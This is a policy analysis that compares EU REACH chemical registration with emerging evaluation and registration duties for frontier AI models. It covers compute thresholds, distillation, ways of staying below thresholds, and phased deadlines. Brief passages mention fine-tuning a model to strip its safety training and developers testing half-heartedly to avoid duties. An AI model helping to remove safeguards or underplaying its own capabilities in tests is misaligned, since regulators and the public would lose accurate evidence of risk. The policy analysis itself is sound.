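# Phasing in evaluation duties for frontier AI models: lessons from REACH chemical registration

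## REACH registration and the duty to test frontier AI models

REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals, set out in *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). Companies that make or import a chemical in the EU must collect data on its hazards and submit them to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Makers and importers of chemicals already on the market were given extra time to register, until 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending mainly on annual volume.

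Governments have begun to ask the developers of the most capable AI models for test results on serious risks. They must decide which products to cover first, how long to give firms to comply, and how far to rely on tests that firms run themselves, as the EU did when it adopted REACH in 2006. The EU now has nearly two decades of experience with those choices. No phased duty on AI developers has run long enough for anyone to measure its effects, so any lessons from REACH for AI are inferences by analogy.

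### The problem REACH addressed

Before REACH, EU law required companies to test a new chemical before selling it, but not a chemical that was already on the market by 1981. The European Commission's 2001 white paper on chemicals policy counted 100,106 of these older substances and estimated that they made up more than 99% of the volume on the market. Most of the chemicals people were exposed to therefore fell under the weaker rules. If an authority suspected that an older substance was harmful, it had to show the risk itself, usually with little data.

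The preamble to the European Union's REACH regulation traces the reform to a review of four earlier chemicals laws. The review found that national rules diverged and that the EU needed to do more to protect health and the environment. REACH required manufacturers and importers to generate the data, assess the risks and recommend precautions. The article *REACH: Toward the Safer Management of Chemicals* describes this reversal of the burden of proof as the law's most distinctive feature. Legislators applied the responsibility only above a certain volume so that firms could bear the cost.

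### "No data, no market"

Article 5 of REACH is headed "No data, no market". If a substance requires registration, nobody may manufacture it in the EU or place it on the market there until it is registered. Any company that makes or imports one tonne or more of such a substance per year must register it. A manufacturer outside the EU can appoint an "only representative" inside it to take on the importers' obligations. Small-scale research mostly uses less than one tonne and so needs no registration, and a company developing a product or process can get a five-year exemption by notifying ECHA.

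To register a substance, a company submits a dossier that identifies the company and the substance, describes how the substance is made and used, classifies its hazards and gives guidance on safe use. The core of the dossier is a set of study summaries on separate endpoints, which are properties on which the law requires data, such as toxicity to reproduction. The minimum set grows with annual tonnage. Article 10 requires summaries rather than full study reports, though the company must hold the full reports or have permission to refer to them. The company can also indicate that an experienced assessor has reviewed parts of the dossier, but it chooses the assessor.

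REACH does not require a new test for every endpoint in a dossier. A company may instead use an adaptation, which is either a substitute for a standard test or a justified reason for not testing. One common adaptation is read-across, which fills a gap in the data for one substance with results from a similar one. Article 13 encourages such methods, largely to spare laboratory animals. For the more demanding tests on substances registered at 100 tonnes or more, the company may submit a proposal to test instead of a result. A dossier can therefore meet the entry requirement before anyone has run some of the most informative studies on the substance.

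ECHA first checks that a dossier contains every required element, without judging its scientific merit. A dossier that passes gets a registration number, which gives the firm access to the market. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) reports that 5,435 companies submitted 33,363 dossiers for the 2018 deadline. By the end of August, the agency had granted numbers to 32,515 submissions and rejected around 1%, while some firms still had to supply information under an agreed extension.

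ECHA may later run a compliance check, which examines whether the dossier's content meets the legal requirements, and it can order the company to supply what is missing. The National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reported that the agency had checked 23% of all submitted dossiers by the end of 2024. ECHA also rules on testing proposals, and national authorities evaluate individual substances that raise concern. The results can lead to restrictions on a chemical or to a requirement that firms seek authorisation to use it. National authorities, not ECHA, enforce the law against companies. In practice, the quick check controls entry to the market, and the more thorough compliance check covers only a minority of products already on sale.

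### How much companies submitted

On 1 June 2018, the day after the last registration deadline, ECHA announced that 13,620 companies had submitted 88,319 dossiers on 21,551 substances, according to the compliance firm 3E (2018). Ireland's Health and Safety Authority repeated the counts of companies and substances in *21 551 chemicals on EU market now registered* (2018). These totals count submissions, and not all of the dossiers were listed as complete at that point. A copy of ECHA's table in CIRS's *Data analysis of REACH registration from 2010-2018* lists 82,874 complete dossiers, covering 20,608 substances.

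ECHA's *General Report 2018* (2019) gives somewhat higher counts of dossiers (93,376) and substances (22,059), but a lower, round figure of 13,000 for companies. The agency kept receiving registrations after the deadline, which probably explains most of the extra dossiers and substances. Dossiers outnumber substances by about four to one because each company registers for itself, even when several share the same hazard data. Ethanol alone had 214 registrations in the 1-to-100-tonne range.

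Before the law took effect, officials projected that 30,000 substances would be registered. The actual total was more than 8,000 lower. According to 3E, ECHA guessed that European production may have changed since the projection, or that companies may have decided some chemicals were not worth the cost of registering. If the second guess holds for many of the missing substances, the duty to supply data removed some products from the market as well as documenting others, and a count of dossiers does not measure that effect.

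### What it means to test a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or tends to do. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot will encourage a user to self-harm. The auditor writes a set of prompts, sends them to the model through its API (the interface through which outside software calls it) and examines the replies. This yields evidence, but only part of what a regulator would want. The auditor cannot learn how often users write such prompts or which filters and later training steps shaped the replies, and cannot easily tell whether the developer changed the model afterwards.

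Tests for catastrophic misuse are harder to design. In Hadfield's account, one outcome a government might set is that a model must not raise the risk of a non-state actor developing a bioweapon above the risk that existing non-AI tools already create. To test this, an evaluator might give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, set both a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and compare how far they get. The result depends on how well the harmless task represents the dangerous one and on how hard testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, a practice specialists call red-teaming.

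Chemical regulators have more settled test methods than AI regulators do. When REACH requires a test, the company must normally use a method that the European Commission has set or that the Commission or ECHA recognises. Hadfield describes current red-teaming as largely ad hoc and constantly shifting as models and training methods change. The October 2023 US executive order on AI required some developers to disclose red-team results until its repeal in January 2025, but did not specify which tests to run.

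Developers usually publish their test results in a system card or model report, which also describes the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards. These documents are the closest AI equivalent to a REACH dossier, except that developers have mostly chosen the endpoints themselves.

Several laws now ask for such evidence:

- The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing.
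- California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of systems above a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training) to assess and reduce risks and to report the results to the science ministry.

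The US federal government has formally taken a softer approach. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the arrangement works as licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department had meanwhile used export controls to force one developer to withdraw two models temporarily.

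Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to obtain anything like a registration number before releasing a model. In that respect, both are weaker than REACH's "no data, no market" rule, which at least keeps a product off the market while its registration file is incomplete.

### Complete, compliant, valid and current

REACH shows that data can be good in one sense but not in another. For example, a company that has no reproductive-toxicity study for its solvent might fill the gap with data from a related solvent, a method called read-across.

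The dossier is complete if the company has filled in the endpoint and attached a justification. It is compliant if that justification meets REACH's conditions for read-across, which takes a trained assessor to decide. The evidence is scientifically valid if the related solvent does predict this one's effects on reproduction. A compliant justification can still be wrong, and a sound prediction can fail to comply because the company documented it badly. Finally, the dossier is current if it still matches today's volume, uses and state of knowledge, so one that was accurate in 2010 may now be out of date.

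The first two properties diverged in 2018. ECHA reported that the vast majority of companies submitted complete dossiers for that year's deadline, but it found gaps in the data on long-term effects in more than three quarters of its compliance checks. Most of those checks targeted substances of potential concern. Currency also remains a problem. ECHA's latest report on how the law operates lists a lack of timely updates among the obstacles to managing chemicals, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). The same report found that dossier quality had improved, according to the Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026).

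The same distinctions apply to a report on an AI model, but their relative importance differs. Completeness is easy to check, for example by seeing whether the developer reported a test for help with bioweapons. Compliance is harder to judge than for chemicals, because a rule that asks for "state-of-the-art" testing gives an inspector a less definite standard than a prescribed method does. Validity depends largely on whether the testers brought out the model's full ability. A model that fails a task under clumsy prompting may succeed for a more skilful user, in which case the report understates the danger even if every statement in it is true. Currency can lapse within weeks. A solvent's toxicity does not change, but a developer can retrain a model or alter its filters, and the old results then no longer describe the model in use.

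### Earlier proposals to register AI models

Dodds compared AI regulation with chemical regulation in a 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, which he offered as a thought experiment. For well-defined uses such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, companies would register their systems with standard documentation, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs, much as REACH registrants do. Dodds acknowledged the main weakness, which is that sharing works best where products need similar data, and perhaps only a few uses of AI do. A second weakness is that he assumed narrow systems, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test it against.

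*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposes a regime for general models that combines registration with a process for setting safety standards and powers to enforce them. Its suggested standards include risk assessment before deployment and outside scrutiny of the model. Of the proposals here, it comes closest to REACH in asking developers to produce new evidence as well as hand over what they already have.

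McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, cite REACH as a precedent, alongside US registers of medical products and nuclear material, and note that it requires more extensive safety data than the US Food and Drug Administration's registers do. Their own proposed registry is deliberately much less demanding. Before deployment, a developer would report details such as the model's size, training compute, training data and security measures, along with the methods and results of any evaluations it had conducted. The registry would not require a licence or impose mandatory standards. Developers would have to confirm or update their entries twice a year or face a fine set as a percentage of turnover, which is the proposal's most direct measure for keeping the registry up to date.

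Hadfield, a co-author of that paper, had already proposed a national registry with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023, and restated the case in 2026. Developers would make confidential disclosures to the government and face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries. Commercial buyers would have to verify that a model is registered, as employers check that a recruit may legally work. If the government found that a model posed a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, which would make further sales unlawful.

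Hadfield's proposed registry adopts REACH's requirement to register before going to market, but not its minimum data requirements. A developer that had run almost no tests could lawfully register by disclosing that fact. Hadfield argues that governments do not yet know enough to say which tests they want, and that a registry would help them build the expertise to decide. That seems a fair reply for the first years of a regime, but such a registry could secure complete and fairly current information while doing little for validity. For that, Hadfield looks to a separate scheme, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which governments would license private firms to turn broad safety goals into specific test protocols.

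Both registry proposals would also start with new models. McKernon and colleagues would set the threshold above every model deployed before their paper appeared, and Hadfield's group suggested one just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. By contrast, when the EU adopted REACH in 2006, nearly all the chemicals that lacked data were already on sale.

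## Thresholds by tonnage, training compute and capability

A threshold in a safety law can determine whom the law covers, how much evidence they must provide and by when. REACH used annual tonnage for all three. The main AI laws use training compute, mostly to determine whom they cover. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs.

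### How REACH used tonnage

According to *Registration*, a guide from the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, the one-tonne threshold for registration applies to each legal entity, and an importer has to add up the amounts of a substance in all the mixtures it brings in. A company's annual volume puts it in one of four tonnage bands. Each band adds an annex of data requirements to those of the bands below. For phase-in substances, the chemicals already on the market before REACH, the band also set the registration deadline.

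| Tonnes per year | Annexes that apply | Main additions to the data | Deadline for phase-in substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Physical and chemical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin sensitisation, a bacterial mutation test, short-term toxicity to water fleas and algae | 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | VII and VIII | A 28-day repeated-dose study, a screening test for reproductive toxicity, short-term toxicity to fish, a chemical safety report | 2018 |
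| 100 to 1,000 | VII to IX | A 90-day repeated-dose study, a study of harm to the developing fetus, long-term aquatic toxicity | 2013 |
| 1,000 and up | VII to X | Further studies of reproduction and development and, in some cases, a cancer study | 2010 |

Under REACH, a company that makes 90 tonnes of a solvent a year must provide data on the effects of 28 days of repeated exposure. At 110 tonnes, it must provide data on 90 days of exposure or propose a study to obtain them.

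REACH uses volume as a proxy for exposure, because the more of a chemical companies make, the more workers, consumers and rivers are likely to come into contact with it. Volume also tracks ability to pay, since revenue from a product sold by the thousand tonnes can usually cover an expensive animal study.

### Hazard overrides

Ordering by volume alone would have left some chemicals already known to be dangerous until 2018, so legislators moved two groups up to the 2010 deadline. The first was substances that the EU had classified in the top two categories of carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxins (CMRs), at one tonne or more a year. The second was substances classified as very toxic to aquatic life with long-lasting effects, at 100 tonnes or more a year.

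The overrides changed only the registration deadline. A carcinogen made at five tonnes a year had to be registered more than seven years earlier than its tonnage alone would have required, but it needed only the data required for its tonnage band. It did not need a chemical safety report, which REACH requires from 10 tonnes a year.

They also depended on hazards already being known. A substance not tested for cancer had no classification as a carcinogen, so its deadline was the one for its tonnage band. This gap was probably not small. One study for the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) concluded that the 1-to-10-tonne band would contain over 100 substances with serious, still unknown CMR properties.

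REACH has a partial remedy in Annex III, which applies to phase-in substances in the lowest tonnage band. The registrant must submit the full Annex VII data if predictions or other evidence suggest that the substance is carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction, or that it persists and builds up in living things. The same applies if the substance has widely dispersed uses and is likely to pose some other hazard. Otherwise, the registrant need only submit data on physical and chemical properties. ECHA compiled an inventory of substances likely to meet the criteria, and registrants who claim the reduced requirements must document why their substance does not meet them. Because a prediction can trigger the full requirements, a company cannot avoid them simply by never running the expensive test.

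### What the tonnage bands left thin

REACH requires the least data for the lowest tonnage band, and the Commission ordered three studies on whether to require more. The first found that all six options were economically justified, but it may have underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits to companies that use the chemicals. The second looked only at requiring chemical safety reports for CMRs in the band and estimated a net benefit of about €16.4 million. The third, begun in 2016, found that every option it assessed gave better value than the existing rules. In 2018 the Commission nevertheless postponed a decision until it had assessed whether small firms could afford the extra tests. The evidence favoured a lower threshold for fuller data, but the size of the net benefit was uncertain.

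Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, are exempt from registration. The Commission was supposed to review whether to register some of them. Its study described how other countries register new polymers and how regulators might group them by hazard, but gave no method for identifying the polymers of concern among those already on the market. The Commission planned another study.

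Intermediates are chemicals that a factory uses up in making other chemicals. They account for 117 million of the 330 million tonnes of chemicals produced in the EU. A company that keeps an intermediate under "strictly controlled conditions" can submit a much lighter dossier, on the reasoning that hardly anyone comes into contact with it.

In 2011 ECHA began checking whether substances registered by this route were intermediates. About 95% of the dossiers it examined contained no information on the use. After ECHA asked the registrants for more, only 60% of cases had enough information to confirm that the substance was an intermediate. By 2016, more than half of the dossiers checked had sufficient information. ECHA had given priority to substances of very high concern, so the figures may not hold for intermediates in general. They do show that companies could easily claim the lighter duty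 without supporting the claim.

Companies also need not state the tonnage of an intermediate kept under controlled conditions, and under a later agreement that tonnage does not count towards the substance's tonnage band. An authority has to send an inspector to check whether a company has supplied the right data for its volume. The European Commission acknowledged that neither authorities nor the public know accurately how much of these chemicals companies make or import.

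### Training-compute thresholds in the EU

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds for AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one at 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

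The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing resources in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

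A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model harmless. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

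The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power is the nearest AI equivalent of the REACH hazard overrides, but it goes further because designation brings the full set of duties, not just an earlier date. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using it on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the automatic threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, a step with no equivalent for carcinogens under REACH. This step is difficult because the Commission's guidelines focus on models that produce language, images or video.

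### Calculating training compute

For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to process the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

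Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well over the EU's higher threshold. With the same number of parameters, it would have crossed that threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. If each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that, training the model in this example would take 10,000 chips about twelve weeks.

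The European Commission allows a developer's best estimate of training compute to be off by up to 30% either way. That makes no difference for a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it matters near the 10^25 threshold, where a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the EU compute threshold that applies to the original model.

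The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this high bar as a way to spare most companies that adapt models, and it does spare them. However, compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. A company that fine-tuned a model to ignore its safety training might need only a tiny fraction of the one-third threshold. The original developer would still have to assess systemic risks, but the company that removed the safeguards would not become a provider under the indicative test.

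### Compute and revenue tests in US states

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as US states that have enacted laws on frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, describes the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as 10^26 FLOP combined with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and the revenue test exempts a small company even if it trains a very large model. A Massachusetts bill uses the same combination.

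A Michigan bill sets its thresholds by spending instead. It would cover a developer that had spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous twelve months. The second test would capture the cost of experiments that precede a cheap final training run. CSIS suggests that the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, though the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more.

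The choice of threshold may soon matter more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes three federal proposals that would give a new regulator the power to set up an evaluations regime and block dangerous models. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would then risk a delayed release as well as paperwork.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and limits on deployment. A typical threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

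| Threshold | Whom does it cover? | Does it set how much evidence they owe? | Does it set when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH tonnage | Companies at 1 tonne or more | Yes, in four bands | Yes, for phase-in substances |
| EU training compute | Providers above 10^23 FLOP | Yes, in two tiers | Only the two-week notification |
| California and New York compute and revenue | Large developers above 10^26 FLOP | No further tiers above the line | No |
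| Capability levels in developers' frameworks | Each developer's own models | Partly, but they mainly set safeguards | Yes, when a model reaches the level |

None of these laws sets earlier deadlines for existing models that used more training compute, the way REACH did for chemicals with higher tonnages. In the EU, the compliance date depends on when a model reached the market.

### Compute is a different kind of proxy from tonnage

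Harm from a product depends on what it can do and how many people it reaches. Tonnage is a rough measure of a chemical's reach, and training compute is a rough measure of a model's ability. Neither measures hazard directly. A thousand tonnes of a chemical may be harmless, and a very capable model may be well protected or have no particular skill in biology.

A compute threshold does not measure how widely a model is used. When a chemical's sales grow enough to move it into a higher tonnage band, its maker must submit more data. A model that goes from a thousand users to a hundred million stays at the same compute level unless its developer trains it further. The EU can consider a model's impact when deciding whether to designate it, but the automatic trigger is based only on compute.

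*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the AI Act as making high-impact capabilities necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as posing systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risk separately. The compute threshold therefore supports a presumption that a model has such capabilities, but someone still has to show what those capabilities could do.

Unlike tonnage, compute also becomes a less reliable proxy over time. A tonne of solvent exposes roughly as many people this year as last if companies use it the same way, but a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year as methods and data improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats compute as most useful for a first filter to find models that deserve closer evaluation.

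#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the EU guidelines, the developer does not have to count the compute used to train the large model.

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 1 trillion tokens of training text. A developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on that text and 4 trillion other tokens. Training the smaller model takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the generated text is not public, the developer must also count the compute used to generate it, which adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the EU's higher threshold, and excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model.

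This gap may be narrower for a developer that distils its own model. The European Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. It is unclear how this fits with the rule on parent compute.

Distillation is attractive for reasons unrelated to regulation. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a study of models with up to 14 billion parameters, notes that at this size distillation typically gives better results than reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and costs far less. The study did not test larger models, so it does not show that distilled models can match frontier models, but it does suggest that capable small models will keep appearing whatever measure the law uses for its thresholds.

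#### Inference-time compute

Many recent models do better on hard problems when they have more computing time for inference (producing answers after training), so a model's capability depends partly on how a user runs it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 training-compute threshold.

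*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include inference compute, because developers can trade it against training compute. That is right about performance, but it is hard to turn into a threshold because a developer knows the training total before release, whereas users decide afterwards how long to let the model think. It would be easier to keep the training-compute threshold and require the developer to test the model with as much inference compute as a serious user could afford.

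#### More models above the line

Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models over time. When the EU guidelines came out in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. CSIS reported that in May 2026, Epoch AI's data listed around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above 10^26. These counts are probably too low, because they rely on outside estimates and developers often do not disclose the compute they used.

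In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's higher threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to this. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but not work on the systemic-risk criteria.

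That order of priorities is awkward. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, so as those improve, more models will exceed 10^25 FLOP without being near the frontier. Their developers can ask for release from the extra duties, but each request takes up the Commission's time. Raising the automatic threshold would reduce that work, but it would also put distilled and specialised models further below it, which makes the designation criteria more important.

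### Staying below a threshold

Thresholds give companies a reason to stay just under them. In their summary of expert workshops held in 2023, Toner and Fist cite the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expected AI developers to find similarly creative ways to account for compute.

Under REACH, each legal entity counts its own volume, so two subsidiaries that import 0.9 tonnes each could both avoid registering. But the deadlines depended on the highest annual tonnage since 1 June 2007, so a company could not postpone its deadline by cutting production at the last minute.

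It is unclear whether many companies split or trimmed their volumes. The 2018 review's discussion of registration quality covers doubtful intermediates and companies that registered outside the required joint submission, but it gives no figures on volume splitting. Fewer substances were registered than originally projected, which may be partly because companies dropped below one tonne, but ECHA's own guesses would explain the shortfall equally well.

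There are more ways to get around a compute threshold than a tonnage threshold. *Beyond Training*, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use an unusually large amount of compute for inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that basic questions about how to count compute have more than one defensible answer, such as whether to count a failed stretch of training twice. The EU guidelines now settle some of these questions, including how to treat synthetic data and failed experiments whose results the developer discards. US states could settle them differently from one another, so a model might be covered in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

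Legislators have found it hard to write rules against specific ways of avoiding a threshold, such as distillation. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the final text omits the clause. CSIS points out that a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models made by other methods. A model below the threshold is also not in itself evidence of avoidance, since developers have strong commercial reasons to make models cheaper.

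### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger, based on company spending. As an illustration, they suggest a law covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. A high spending threshold would spare start-ups, and they estimate that only five to ten US firms produce frontier systems.

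Part of the case for basing thresholds on a developer's spending is practical. The list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, and a legislator can understand a budget more easily than a FLOP count. A developer also could not avoid the threshold by splitting its work among many small models.

They also argue that some serious risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a rival state build dangerous systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system, or combine a capable model that knows little biology with a weaker one that knows a lot. Bank regulators face a similar problem, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so medicines regulators approve products one at a time.

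A spending test's main weakness is that it misses dangerous work by small companies. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, he objected that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it targeted. The objection applies equally to a $1 billion test, which might not cover a small laboratory with a model for designing proteins. The EU's power to designate individual models would fill that gap, and a law could include both.

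Companies can also manipulate spending, for example by placing research in separate subsidiaries. Counting each legal entity's spending separately, as REACH does with tonnage, would not address this. It would help to cover closely related companies as a group, which Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for.

A spending test identifies which companies to cover, but not which of their models need a full evaluation or how extensive it should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements would still concern particular models. A regulator would probably need a company's budget to decide whether to cover it, and something like compute or capability to decide which models to test and how thoroughly. California and New York already combine the two kinds of test, but they measure companies by revenue rather than spending, which could miss a developer that spends billions before it earns much.

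### The circularity of capability thresholds

A capability threshold targets what regulators care about more directly than a compute threshold does, but applying it requires much of the evidence the duty was meant to produce. If a developer owes more evidence when its model can give real help with a cyberattack, someone must first test whether the model can.

A developer that would face new duties after a bad result therefore has a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan call these incentives perverse, especially while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about such capabilities. They add that dangerous capabilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

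For the largest models, the EU AI Act's compute threshold avoids the problem of having to evaluate a model to learn whether it must be evaluated. A provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it even if the provider has found nothing worrying, and to seek an exemption it must present evidence that the model's capabilities are limited. Below the threshold, the problem remains, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) asks whether every general-purpose model must be evaluated to see if it poses systemic risk. The Act gives no obvious answer, so the paper expects the compute threshold to serve as the cutoff in practice, even though it is formally only a presumption.

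REACH's hazard overrides set an early deadline for carcinogens, but an untested carcinogen did not qualify. Annex III eased this problem for the lowest tonnage band by using predictions in place of finished tests. An AI law could similarly require a short, fixed set of screening tests for every model above a low compute threshold, and a full evaluation for any model that scored above a set level. Developers could then no longer avoid the full evaluation by declining to test. They could still test half-heartedly, so the regulator would have to specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities.

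## Staggered deadlines, grace periods and grandfathering

REACH gave some companies eleven years to register chemicals they already sold. The EU AI Act gives developers two years to bring models into compliance if they were on the market before its duties began. Legislators can delay a duty in several ways, which differ in what a firm has to do in the meantime.

### Five forms of delay

| Form | How it works | Example |
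|---|---|---|
| Staggered deadlines | Different groups must comply on different dates | REACH registration in 2010, 2013 and 2018 |
| Grace period before duties apply | The law is in force, but nobody has to comply yet | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, August 2024 to August 2025 |
| Period without penalties | The duty applies, but the regulator cannot or will not punish a breach | The same duties, August 2025 to August 2026 |
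| Grandfathering | Products already on sale stay there under later or lighter duties | AI models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 |
| Conditional deferral | A firm may omit a test for now if it files a plan for running it | REACH testing proposals |

If a developer released one AI model in the EU on 1 August 2025 and another on 1 September, grandfathering gives it until 2 August 2027 to comply for the first. It had to comply for the second on the day of release, but the European Commission could not fine it for another eleven months.

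A regulator also learns different amounts under each form. During a grace period, it has no right to any of the new evidence. During a period without penalties, conscientious firms submit evidence, but others may not. A conditional deferral gives the regulator a record of which test is missing and how the firm plans to run it.

Legislators often combine staggered deadlines, grace periods and grandfathering. REACH, for example, grandfathered solvents that were already on sale, set their registration deadlines by tonnage, and let their makers file a plan for a long-term toxicity study in place of the study itself.

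### The REACH calendar

REACH took effect on 1 June 2007. To get the later deadlines for a phase-in substance, a company had to pre-register it between 1 June and 1 December 2008. Article 28 required only the substance's name, the company's contact details, the expected deadline and tonnage band, and the names of any similar substances whose data might help. Companies that did not pass one tonne a year until after 2008 could still pre-register, up to twelve months before the relevant deadline.

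Companies therefore had to identify themselves to get the delay. ECHA could then publish a list of the substances it expected companies to register, and companies that had named the same substance could find one another and share data.

| Deadline | Time since REACH took effect | Phase-in substances due | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 3.5 years | 1,000 tonnes or more a year, plus known hazards from lower bands | 27,418 complete dossiers for 5,346 substances by the end of 2011 |
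| 31 May 2013 | 6 years | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 9,030 submissions given a registration number |
| 31 May 2018 | 11 years | 1 to 100 tonnes | 32,515 submissions given a number by the end of August |

The first two turnout figures come from the European Commission's 2018 review. They are not quite comparable, because the first includes dossiers that arrived in the year after the deadline. The Commission attributed the 2010 turnout to good cooperation among everyone involved, but found that many of those dossiers did not comply with the law. It concluded that companies had largely met the 2013 deadline.

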